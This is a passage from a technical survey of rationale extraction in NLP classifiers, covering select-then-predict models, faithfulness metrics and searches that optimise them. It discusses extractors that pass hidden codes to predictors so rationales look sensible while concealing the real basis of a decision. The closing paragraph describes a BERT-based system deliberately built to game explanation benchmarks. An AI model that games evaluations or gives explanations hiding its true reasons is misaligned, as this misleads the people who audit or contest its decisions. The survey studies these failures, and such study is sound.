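One sentence is enough for FEVER, where a single line of a Wikipedia article often shows whether the claim is true. On MultiRC, the classifier gets nearly the same F1 score from one sentence, even though every human-marked rationale has at least two. It is probably not combining evidence in the way the dataset's designers intended. The method fails on Movie Reviews because, according to Glockner and colleagues, reviews discuss both good and bad points, so a single document contains strong evidence for both labels.

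Sentence rationales are easy to read but imprecise. As Glockner and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier used only the selected sentence, but only part of that sentence may have mattered. Sentences also vary in length, which makes them hard to compare with rationales of a fixed number of words.

### Setting the length

Researchers usually set the rationale length k to the average length of human-marked rationales or to a fixed share of the text, or they use several lengths, as in AOPC.

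The human average depends on which part of the dataset is measured. Jain and colleagues report that people marked 9% of the words in the Movie Reviews training set but 31% in the test set. For an average review, rounding these figures to 10% and 30% gives rationales of about 80 and 240 words, and Jain and colleagues used 30%.

A system can also have an upper limit on rationale length instead of an exact length. The extraction method in *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) has a budget B, which allows at most Bn words, rounded up, for a text of n words. With a budget of 0.3, the rationale for the 13-word film review from the first section could have up to four words. A system can also learn the length of each rationale if it is penalized for every word it selects.

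### Learning to select words

Lei and colleagues used this last approach in the system that most later select-then-predict classifiers follow. An extractor reads the whole text and computes, for each word, the probability of selecting it. A predictor then reads only the selected words. (In their paper the extractor is the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder".) Both learn together by minimising one cost:

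cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the extractor selects word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second adds a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word, and the third adds λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases.

In their experiments on beer reviews, λ₂ was twice λ₁. In the eight-word example, the pair 3 and 8 has two selected words and three switches, because the text ends after word 8. Its penalty is 2λ₁ + 3λ₂ = 8λ₁. The pair 3 and 4 has two switches and a penalty of 6λ₁. The system will therefore select the scattered pair over the adjacent one only if its squared error is lower by more than 2λ₁. This design allows both scattered words and spans but penalises scattered words more, whereas the top-k and contiguous rules impose one type on every text.

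Training such a system is difficult because selection is all or nothing. A slight change in the extractor's parameters changes the probabilities of the words, but there is no gradient through a choice between 0 and 1. Averaging the cost over all possible selections would solve this, but an average beer review of 145 words has more than 10⁴³ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few selections at random and estimated the gradient from those:

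gradient for the extractor ≈ average of cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | text)/∂θ

In this formula, θ denotes the extractor's parameters and p(z | text) is the probability of the selection z. The update makes selections with lower loss more likely relative to those with higher loss. This is the REINFORCE algorithm from reinforcement learning. Its estimates are noisy because the whole selection gets a single score, which doesn't show which words helped.

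On the beer reviews, 96% of the words the system selected when predicting the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that selected words by attention. This measures plausibility, and the test is fairly easy because a review often covers each aspect in one sentence.

Jain and colleagues had more trouble with the method. They rebuilt it with BERT and trained it five times on SST with different random starting points. The F1 score ranged from 0.47, about as good as guessing, to 0.84. They also needed 20 runs per dataset to find suitable penalties, and in many of these the extractor selected the entire text or nothing. To compare rationales of equal length, they had to cut the selections to k words.

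### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues designed FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding) to avoid this instability. It has three parts:

1. A support model, which is an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. Its only purpose is to provide word scores.
2. An extractor, which applies the top-k or contiguous rule to those scores. It can also be a separate network that learns to reproduce the rule's choices.
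3. A predictor, which is a new classifier that trains and predicts on rationales alone.

Each part trains separately, so REINFORCE is unnecessary. The scores don't have to be faithful to the support model either. Attention may be a poor guide to what the support model relied on, but the words it picks are still the only words from the text that the predictor reads. (For MultiRC and Evidence Inference, the predictor also reads the question.)

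Jain and colleagues tested two scoring methods, gradients and the attention weights of the classification token. The figures are macro F1 scores against the true labels, averaged over five runs:

| Scoring method and type | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Movie Reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Gradients, contiguous | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
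| Gradients, top-k | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Attention, contiguous | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Attention, top-k | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The choice of scoring method matters most on SST, where attention is better than gradients by at least 0.11. On MultiRC, gradients are better by 0.03 or 0.04.

Jain and colleagues' results for FRESH don't support their remark that top-k rationales seem to do slightly better than contiguous ones. Of the ten pairs in the table, contiguous rationales lead in five and top-k in three, and two are tied. With their retrained versions of two older systems included, top-k leads by only nine to eight. Most of the differences are also within the variation between runs. The exception is attention on AG News, where the worst top-k run (0.90) beat the best contiguous run (0.89). Topic words such as names of teams and companies may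 be scattered through a news item, which would explain an advantage for top-k there, but one clear result out of ten is weak evidence.

The type of rationale mattered more when Jain and colleagues let the length vary between texts. In this "global" version, the total number of rationale words is fixed across the dataset, and texts with many high-scored words get longer rationales. For contiguous rationales, the global version had a lower F1 score in all ten comparisons, and the p-value was below 0.05 in five of them. The largest loss was 0.043, on AG News with gradients. Jain and colleagues report that varying the length made no significant difference, but this is true only of top-k rationales. Selecting the same share of words from every text was therefore the safer choice for contiguous rationales.

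All of these scores measure how well a new classifier can do with the rationales, so they don't show that the support model relied on the same words.

### What people can do with spans and scattered words

Jain and colleagues' user study with random passages from film reviews (see the first section) also tested extracted rationales and scattered words, and included a second dataset, MultiRC. Three workers guessed the label from each rationale and rated its readability out of 5.

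| Source of the words | Type | Accuracy, Movie Reviews | Readability, Movie Reviews | Accuracy, MultiRC | Readability, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Span | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH | Scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues' system | Span | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues' system | Scattered | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| Random | Span | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
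| Random | Scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

In every comparison, spans were more readable than scattered words from the same source. On MultiRC the difference was 1.18 points for FRESH and 1.10 for random words, so it comes mostly from the form of the rationale. FRESH's scattered words from film reviews were surprisingly readable, perhaps because the high-scoring words often came in phrases.

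Treviso and colleagues cite this study as a reason to encourage contiguous rationales. That is reasonable if the aim is readable rationales, but the results for random spans confirm that readability is no evidence of faithfulness. Workers probably did well with random spans from film reviews because 30% of a review is over 200 words and will usually contain an opinion. On MultiRC, workers gave only four more correct answers per 100 texts with FRESH's spans than with random spans. The spans from Lei and colleagues' system were about as readable as FRESH's, but workers who saw them did no better than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

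### The limits of "faithful by construction"

Researchers still claim that select-then-predict classifiers are faithful by construction. For example, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes Lei and colleagues' design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

But this guarantee covers only the predictor. The extractor reads the full text, so a word outside the rationale can affect which words it selects and therefore the prediction. In the extreme case, the extractor predicts the label itself and uses the rationale to signal it to the predictor.

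A rationale can be short, unbroken and sufficient for the prediction but explain nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this "degeneration" and gives the example of an extractor that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can learn to tell first words from last words and always be right.

A rationale can also look sensible without showing the real reason for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a film review that mentions Iran and complains that the film is too short. The extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it passes the word "disappointed" to the classifier. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, but anyone reading the rationale will think the classifier was responding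 to the reviewer's disappointment. Someone who wants to contest the decision would have no way of knowing what to object to.

To find out whether real systems leave room for hidden signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a system's prediction from the pattern of selected positions alone, without any words:

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' system | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
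| SST | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDb | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The positions usually revealed something about the prediction, and more for Lei and colleagues' system than for FRESH. This is expected, because only in Lei and colleagues' system does the extractor learn from the predictor's success. But the comparison with chance overstates the problem. The positions also reveal the text's length, which may differ between classes. On Evidence Inference, 39% of the test examples belong to the most common class, so FRESH's 38.9% may not show that the positions reveal anything about the prediction.

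A second test had a better control, the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg guessed the prediction from text length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, first using the full text and then using only the rationale. On AG News, accuracy rose from 41.4% with the full text to 46.8% with the rationales of Lei and colleagues' system and 43.3% with FRESH's. Nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using such signals, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove that the predictors use them.

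Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, strengthen the argument with an example in which an ordinary classifier first reads the full text. If it predicts "positive", the extractor selects the three most positive words, and if it predicts "negative", the three most negative. The predictor can then easily get the label from those words. The rationales would look excellent, but the ordinary classifier has already made the decision, for reasons that remain unknown.

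FRESH resembles this more than its separate training might suggest. If the scoring method measures support for the class the support model predicts, the extractor will select evidence for that class. For the film review in the first section, it would select "superb" and "moved" and leave out "drags", and the predictor would almost have to predict "positive". Attention weights are not specific to a class, so they pass on the support model's decision less directly.

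Whether a rationale is faithful depends on what it is supposed to explain. If a predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the full stop is a faithful rationale for the predictor's output, but not for the output of the whole system, which selected the full stop based on other words. Users nearly always want an explanation of the whole system.

### Attempts to close the gap

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words outside the rationale. The extractor's cost now includes this term:

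max(predictor's error − third network's error + h, 0)

The term is zero only if the third network's error exceeds the predictor's by at least h. An extractor that selects only the first or last word leaves all the real evidence outside the rationale, so the third network predicts well and the term increases. This in effect trains the system for comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (*REFER*, 2023) likewise note that select-then-predict classifiers guarantee only sufficiency, and they include both measures in training. That should improve scores on both measures, but it also makes good scores less informative as a test.

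Zheng and colleagues point out that a third network can't rule out signalling. The extractor can select all the real evidence and add the first word or the first two words as a code, and the predictor can ignore everything except the code. The unused evidence would even make the rationale look more convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the classifier predicts from the full text before a selector looks for a rationale. The system then checks that the classifier predicts the same label from the rationale alone. Because the prediction comes first, the selector can no longer influence it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. With FRESH, by contrast, F1 on SST falls from 0.90 to 0.81 or lower.

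Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal gives a much weaker guarantee. The selected words support the prediction, but they may not be the words that led to it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many rationales can pass the check. For "A dull and boring film", either adjective would pass. Their proposal is a post hoc rationale with a sufficiency test added, so the doubts about such tests also apply to it. Zheng and colleagues object that the classifier has to judge texts with missing words, on which its predictions may be arbitrary. They would rather extract the rationale before the prediction and require an extractor that people can understand, though they don't offer one.

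*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent work on the problem, shows how an extractor can create a misleading pattern even when the dataset contains none. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so a full stop carries no information about the label. If the extractor happens to select a full stop in 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, 80% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the extractor for selecting them in positive reviews even more often.

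Liu and colleagues had an extractor select 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor did not do well on new reviews, so its 95% looks more like memorisation than a code shared with the extractor, although such a code could develop from memorised patterns.

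Their remedy uses an attacker, a second extractor trained to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. The predictor learns to give every class the same probability when it sees the attacker's selections. The attacker succeeded very often against Lei and colleagues' design without this extra training, and about half the time with it. A successful attack doesn't always mean that the predictor relies on a meaningless pattern, because the attacker could also select genuine praise from a mixed review that is negative overall.

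Liu and colleagues found that the training also brought the rationales closer to human-marked ones. In predicting ratings of hotel service, the F1 score for this agreement rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while prediction accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a select-then-predict classifier is selecting sensible words. But agreement with people measures plausibility, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the system stopped signalling. The text experiments also used a single random starting point, a weakness given how much the results of Lei and colleagues' design vary.

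The sentence classifier by Glockner and colleagues avoids much of the problem in a simpler way. It scores each sentence without using the others, so a word outside the selected sentence can affect the outcome only by raising its own sentence's score. The classifier therefore cannot choose a label from the whole document and then pick a sentence to match. The failure on Movie Reviews shows that this approach can fail when the evidence is mixed.

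For systems whose extractor reads the whole text, the most direct evidence would come from changing words outside the rationale. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this on a five-class version of SST. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and looked only at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 23% of cases for a version of Lei and colleagues' system and in 34% for the one by Bastings, Aziz and Titov. In the second system, about 70% of the changes were to words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, which is about chance.

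These changes show that the extractors are unstable and hard to predict, but not that they signal the label. A borderline word could drop out after any small edit. Zheng and colleagues excluded cases where the prediction changed, so their results also don't show how often an unselected word affects the prediction. A developer could measure that by replacing unselected words one at a time, rerunning the extractor and predictor, and counting how often the predicted label changes.

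## Choosing scoring method, length and type for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed choosing the scoring method, length and rationale type separately for each text, rather than once for a whole dataset. Their method tries many candidate rationales and keeps the one whose removal changes the classifier's output most. This gave higher comprehensiveness than the best fixed settings but usually lower sufficiency. Much of the gain in comprehensiveness comes directly from this selection rule, because comprehensiveness also measures how much the output changes when the rationale is removed.

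### How the selection works

The study used SST, AG News, MultiRC and the Evidence Inference abstracts. Its six scoring methods were attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. Rationales could be top-k or contiguous, and could cover at most 20% of the text (10% for Evidence Inference). The full procedure for one text is as follows:

1. Score the words with each of the six methods.
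2. For each set of scores, build a top-k and a contiguous rationale at every length up to the limit.
3. Mask each candidate in the text and run the classifier on what is left.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the output on the full text.
5. Keep the candidate that moved it most.

One can also fix some settings and vary only the others. Suppose only the length varies, and a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full text. Masking the top one, two, three and four words lowers this to 0.80, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.58. The procedure keeps three words because masking them lowers the probability most. Masking the fourth as well raises it from 0.55 to 0.58, probably because that word is evidence against the prediction.

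Chrysostomou and Aletras tried four ways to measure the change in step 4. In the formulas below, y is the list of class probabilities for the full text, y′ is the list for the masked text, and m is their average. The last column gives each measure's value when the probabilities of two classes change from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ y log(y/y′) | 0.33 |
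| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(y, m) + ½ KL(y′, m) | 0.10 |
| Perplexity | exp(−Σ y log y′) | 1.70 |
| Fall in the predicted class's probability | p(full) − p(rest) | 0.35 |

Three of the four selection criteria gave almost the same average comprehensiveness, 0.63 or 0.64, but perplexity gave only 0.55. Perplexity as defined here should always select the same candidate as KL divergence, because its logarithm equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the full text. The lower score therefore probably comes from the code rather than from perplexity as a criterion. The main results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

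Trying every length is slow for long texts. An average MultiRC passage has 305 words and a rationale limit of 61 words, so six methods and two types give 732 candidates, each of which needs a run of the classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore tried only lengths of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, which left 120 candidates. With top-k rationales, the search time per text fell from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds on MultiRC and from 1.99 to 0.26 seconds on Evidence Inference, while comprehensiveness fell by only 0.01 on each.

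Two other shortcuts worked less well. One stopped the search once longer rationales added little, which ended it too early on long texts. The other averaged the six sets of scores into one ranking. After masking the rationale, this gave a macro F1 of 63.2, compared with 54.4 for per-text selection (lower is better).

### Top-k and contiguous rationales with fixed settings

These are the best results from using the same scoring method, length and type for every text in a dataset. Both measures are normalised, so higher is better.

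| Measure | Type | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Top-k | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Sufficiency | Contiguous | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Comprehensiveness | Top-k | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | Contiguous | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

On SST, AG News and Evidence Inference, contiguous rationales have better sufficiency and top-k rationales have better comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, the reverse is true. Neither type is therefore more faithful in general, and a study that reported only one measure could have recommended either type.

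Redundancy would explain the usual pattern. An abstract may report a trial's result in one sentence and repeat it in the conclusion. A span of about 36 words, the limit for an average Evidence Inference abstract, can hold the whole sentence, with the treatment, the outcome and the direction of the effect in order. This is often enough to make the prediction, so sufficiency is high, but masking the span leaves the conclusion in place. Scattered words can cover both passages, so masking them affects the prediction more. However, a classifier that receives only those words may be unable to identify which treatment did better.

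If the classifier combines several sentences on MultiRC, one span is unlikely to contain all of them, but removing just one may be enough to change the prediction. This fits the evidence from Carton and colleagues that the marked words in MultiRC depend on each other. However, the differences between the types are only 0.05 on this dataset, and sufficiency is very low for both. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test either explanation.

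The table also doesn't compare rationale types cleanly, because each figure comes from whichever scoring method did best. Chrysostomou's doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, includes the same study and reports a sufficiency of 0.40 for scaled attention on Evidence Inference, slightly below the 0.43 in the table. Scaled attention probably had the best comprehensiveness on that dataset, so the two top-k figures for it may come from different methods, and a practitioner using only one method might not achieve both.

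### Choosing only the length

When the procedure chose only the length, the average top-k rationale shrank from 20% of the text to about 16% on SST and AG News and 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7.5% on Evidence Inference. The reduction on MultiRC is about 15 words.

The shorter rationales were usually less sufficient. In 48 comparisons with the fixed length (six scoring methods, two rationale types and four datasets), sufficiency fell in 42 and rose in two, both with DeepLIFT on Evidence Inference. Comprehensiveness rose in 25, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 13, to the one decimal place the study reports. It increased more for contiguous rationales than for top-k ones, to as much as 1.5 times its value with the fixed length.

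Some loss of sufficiency is expected, because a longer rationale gives the classifier more of the text. Selection can make the loss worse. For example, with the "not" and "good" classifier from the section on sufficiency, masking "not" lowers the probability as much as masking both words, so the one-word rationale ties with the two-word one. A search that keeps the first of two equal candidates will return "not" alone, which is completely insufficient.

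Comprehensiveness fell in ten comparisons, seven on SST and three on AG News, the two datasets with short texts. These falls are harder to explain, because a search that includes the maximum length and keeps the largest drop in probability can't give lower comprehensiveness than that length does. Chrysostomou and Aletras write the range of lengths as "range(1,N)", which in Python leaves out N. If their code does the same, a search with a limit of four words would stop at three, which matters far more than stopping at 60 words instead of 61. The search may also have picked some different candidates because it used Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the largest drop in probability.

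### Choosing all three settings

The next table compares per-text selection with the best fixed result of either type.

| Chosen for each text | SST | MultiRC | AG News | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency** | | | | |
| Nothing (best fixed settings) | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Scoring method, top-k | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Scoring method, contiguous | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
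| Scoring method, length and type | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| **Comprehensiveness** | | | | |
| Nothing (best fixed settings) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Scoring method, top-k | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Scoring method, contiguous | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Scoring method, length and type | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

Choosing the scoring method, length and type together gives the highest comprehensiveness on MultiRC and Evidence Inference. On SST and AG News it ties with choosing only the scoring method for top-k rationales, although Chrysostomou and Aletras describe it as better than every other combination on all four datasets. They make the same claim about macro F1, but choosing only the scoring method is slightly better on SST (56.4 against 56.7) and AG News (68.8 against 69.6). Chrysostomou's thesis limits the F1 claim to MultiRC and Evidence Inference. So for short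 texts there seems to be no reason to vary the length and type as well.

For sufficiency, by contrast, fixed settings are best on SST, MultiRC and Evidence Inference, and on AG News only the variants that keep the length fixed beat them. Choosing the scoring method, length and type for each text loses the most on Evidence Inference, where sufficiency drops from 0.85 to 0.49. Most of this loss comes from choosing the type. Spans are highly sufficient on this dataset, but masking scattered words usually does more damage to the prediction, so the procedure often selects scattered words instead.

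Length accounts for some of the loss too, as the test of different step sizes shows. For contiguous rationales on Evidence Inference, with the scoring method and length chosen per text, coarser steps gave longer rationales and much higher sufficiency:

| Lengths tried | Average length | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 6.1% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Every 2% | 7.1% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
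| Every 5% | 8.4% | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A more thorough search therefore made the rationales better on one measure and worse on the other.

### How much of the gain is built in

The null difference is the same for every rationale of a text, so the candidate whose removal causes the largest fall in the predicted class's probability also has the highest normalised comprehensiveness. Choosing that candidate for each text therefore gives a dataset average at least as high as any fixed setting among the candidates would, even if none of the scoring methods contained any information about the classifier.

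Suppose six random rationales each independently lower the probability by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each lowers it by 0.5 on average, but the best of the six lowers it by 0.86 on average. The gain from picking the best will be smaller in practice because real scoring methods often select the same words. One could measure how much smaller by applying the same selection to an equal number of random rationales. Chrysostomou and Aletras's random baseline has only one set of random scores, so it does not control for the number of attempts.

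The study's criterion, Jensen–Shannon divergence, differs slightly from comprehensiveness because it ignores the direction of the change. If the probability is 0.60 on the full text, a candidate that raises it to 0.95 beats one that lowers it to 0.50, even though only the second has positive comprehensiveness. But when a classifier is already confident, the probability has little room to rise. With two classes, as on SST and MultiRC, both criteria rank candidates that lower the probability in the same order. The two criteria also gave nearly identical results in the study's own comparison.

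Choosing the scoring method per text gave significantly higher comprehensiveness than each of the six methods on all four datasets. These significance tests are uninformative, because the best of six attempts should nearly always beat any one of them. The F1 measure has the same problem because it also depends on masking the rationale.

The same caution applies to the ablation study, which removed scoring methods from the pool one at a time. The best of a smaller pool can never be better than the best of a larger one, so comprehensiveness could only fall or stay the same as the pool shrank. Chrysostomou and Aletras take the fall as a sign that their approach works, but the sizes of the falls are more informative. On Evidence Inference, removing scaled attention lowered comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70, while scaled attention and LIME alone reached 0.80. Plain attention did poorly by itself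 on SST but still improved the pool, so it must have found better rationales than the other methods for some sentences.

Sufficiency is a more independent check because the procedure never runs the classifier on the rationale alone. In the ablation study, sufficiency mostly fell as the pool of methods shrank, except on MultiRC. This drop is better evidence that having several methods helps. On Evidence Inference, sufficiency was 0.38 with all six methods, 0.39 without LIME and 0.15 with the weakest set, input times gradient. The check is still not fully independent, because both measures rely on the same classifier's reaction to incomplete texts and a change in rationale length affects both.

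### The case for the method

The strongest argument for per-text selection is that someone with a new dataset would not know the best fixed settings in advance. The tables identify those settings from the test results themselves, and no scoring method was best everywhere. LIME, for example, had better comprehensiveness than scaled attention on MultiRC but worse on SST. For top-k rationales, choosing the scoring method per text gave significantly better sufficiency than a fixed method in 18 of 24 comparisons (six methods on four datasets), although the selection procedure did not guarantee this gain. Per-text selection is therefore a reasonable safeguard against picking a bad method, even though it often does worse than the best one.

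Full selection also compares better with fixed top-k rationales than the previous table suggests. Switching from top-k to full selection raises sufficiency from 0.37 to 0.39 and comprehensiveness from 0.28 to 0.41 on AG News. On Evidence Inference, it raises sufficiency from 0.43 to 0.49 and comprehensiveness from 0.80 to 0.88. On SST and MultiRC, however, it lowers sufficiency.

Even with the length limit doubled, the selected rationales were still shorter than the fixed-length ones and had higher comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou reports that on Evidence Inference, sufficiency rose from 0.49 to 0.51 for full selection and fell from 0.40 to 0.37 for fixed-length scaled attention.

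Chrysostomou and Aletras also argue that the method helps with error analysis. In one Evidence Inference abstract, a treatment group had significantly better scores after three and six months but not after twelve. The classifier was asked about twelve months and wrongly predicted a significant increase. The fixed-length rationale included the sentence with the correct answer, while the shorter one stopped at the passage that supports the wrong prediction. The shorter rationale is easier to interpret as the reason for the error, but both rationales scored a perfect 1.0 on both measures, so the scores are no reason to prefer it.

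In another example, the fixed rationale for "It's just incredibly dull" is "incredibly", and the selected one is "incredibly dull". The selected rationale is clearly more informative, but its length limit was 40%, compared with 20% for the fixed one, so the example shows the benefit of a longer limit more than the benefit of per-text selection.

The study assumes that the most faithful rationale is the one whose removal changes the output most. Anyone who accepts this can treat the high comprehensiveness as the method's goal rather than as evidence for the method. The experiments then show that the search is computationally practical and how much it reduces sufficiency, but they can't show that the assumption is right. Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the search for the most sufficient rationale to future work.

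### Searching for the best score directly

If a high score makes an explanation good, the search need not be limited to the output of existing scoring methods. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a metric solvable when one can search directly for the explanation with the best score. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also describes search methods that optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

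Some metrics can be optimized without a search. Word omission, for example, achieves the best possible result on any metric that tests whether the scores rank words by the effect of removing each one, so no other scoring method can beat it in a study that uses such a metric.

Zhou and Shah's main target was the difference between comprehensiveness and raw sufficiency, each averaged over every rationale length from zero to the full text. Both depend only on the order of the words, but a text of 19 words, the average in their SST data, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders. They used beam search, which Edin and colleagues later adapted to find the limits of AOPC, and kept the best 100 partial orders at each step. The results for a RoBERTa classifier were as follows:

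| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Raw sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Word omission | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. When it kept only one partial order, it took 0.38 seconds and still gave a difference of 0.697, well above LIME's. Zhou and Shah see no reason to use any other method if these two measures define a good explanation.

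Beam search was best on both measures, so high comprehensiveness probably does not require the loss of sufficiency seen in Chrysostomou and Aletras's study. Their procedure did not use sufficiency to select candidates. Selecting them by the difference between the two measures would be an obvious improvement, but sufficiency could then no longer serve as an independent check.

### Does the search exploit the metric?

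A search for the highest score may exploit flaws in the metric instead of finding good explanations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah tested for this problem in several ways.

They first scored the same explanations on four other metrics. Beam search flipped the label by removing the smallest fraction of words, 25.2% compared with LIME's 28.1%. Removing only its top word flipped 25.0% of labels, close to the best possible result of 26.4%, which word omission achieved. Beam search came third, behind word omission and LIME, on the correlation between a word's rank and the effect of removing that word.

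Random scores did best on the fourth metric, which tests whether the probability rises steadily as words are added from least to most important. Zhou and Shah trace this to a flaw in the metric. A good ranking puts words that count against the prediction first, so the probability should fall before it rises. All four metrics also rely on removing or adding words, so good results on them are only weak evidence that the explanations are faithful in a wider sense.

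Beam search might also rank a word highly only because removing it has a large effect in one particular incomplete sentence. If this happened often, small changes to the ranking should greatly reduce the score. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks. The scores of the beam-search explanations fell slightly faster than the others on two metrics, but beam search still had the best comprehensiveness even when many words had changed places. It therefore seems to benefit only slightly from such isolated effects.

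In the most demanding test, Zhou and Shah gave the SST sentences random labels, so that the original words carried no information about the labels, and then planted words in the texts to match them. A classifier could do well only by using the planted words, so a good explanation should rank them highest. The table gives the share of planted words that rank in the top k, where k is the number of planted words.

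| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in every text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| A sentence, in one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| A sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Replaced words, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Beam search has a clear lead only when one class has a planted sentence and the other has none. Removing the sentence then turns a text of one class into a typical text of the other, which is the kind of change that comprehensiveness measures. When both classes have planted sentences, removing one leaves a text that belongs to neither class. In that case, simple gradients, which had by far the worst comprehensiveness of the real methods, did slightly better than beam search.

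Zhou and Shah conclude that their results largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law, and they recommend the search for practical use. The results show that optimising these measures gives sensible explanations for one classifier of short sentences, but not that a higher score generally means a more faithful explanation. If it did, the best-scoring method should have lost less often in the planted tests, where the answer was largely known.

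### What a metric shows once it is the target

Zhou and Shah argue that definitions and evaluations are interchangeable. Any metric defines an explanation, namely the one that scores best on it, and any scoring method defines a metric, such as similarity to that method's own output. One could therefore "prove" that LIME is the best method by measuring how similar every explanation is to LIME's. Nobody would accept that result, and it is the same kind of result when a method that optimises comprehensiveness scores best on comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues cite a related objection, that metrics based on removing words may measure only how similar two scoring methods are.

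The score of an optimised explanation still describes the classifier, since it gives the largest effect the search could find. Edin and colleagues compare ordinary scoring methods against it. If LIME reaches 0.682 and the search 0.740, LIME has little left to gain on this measure, and small improvements to its score are probably not worth much effort.

This reading assumes that nobody has adjusted the classifier to the metric. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately did so by adding a second BERT model that recognises whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and rationales stay essentially the same. The system gives the predicted class a probability of 1 for a rationale alone and 0 for a text without its rationale.

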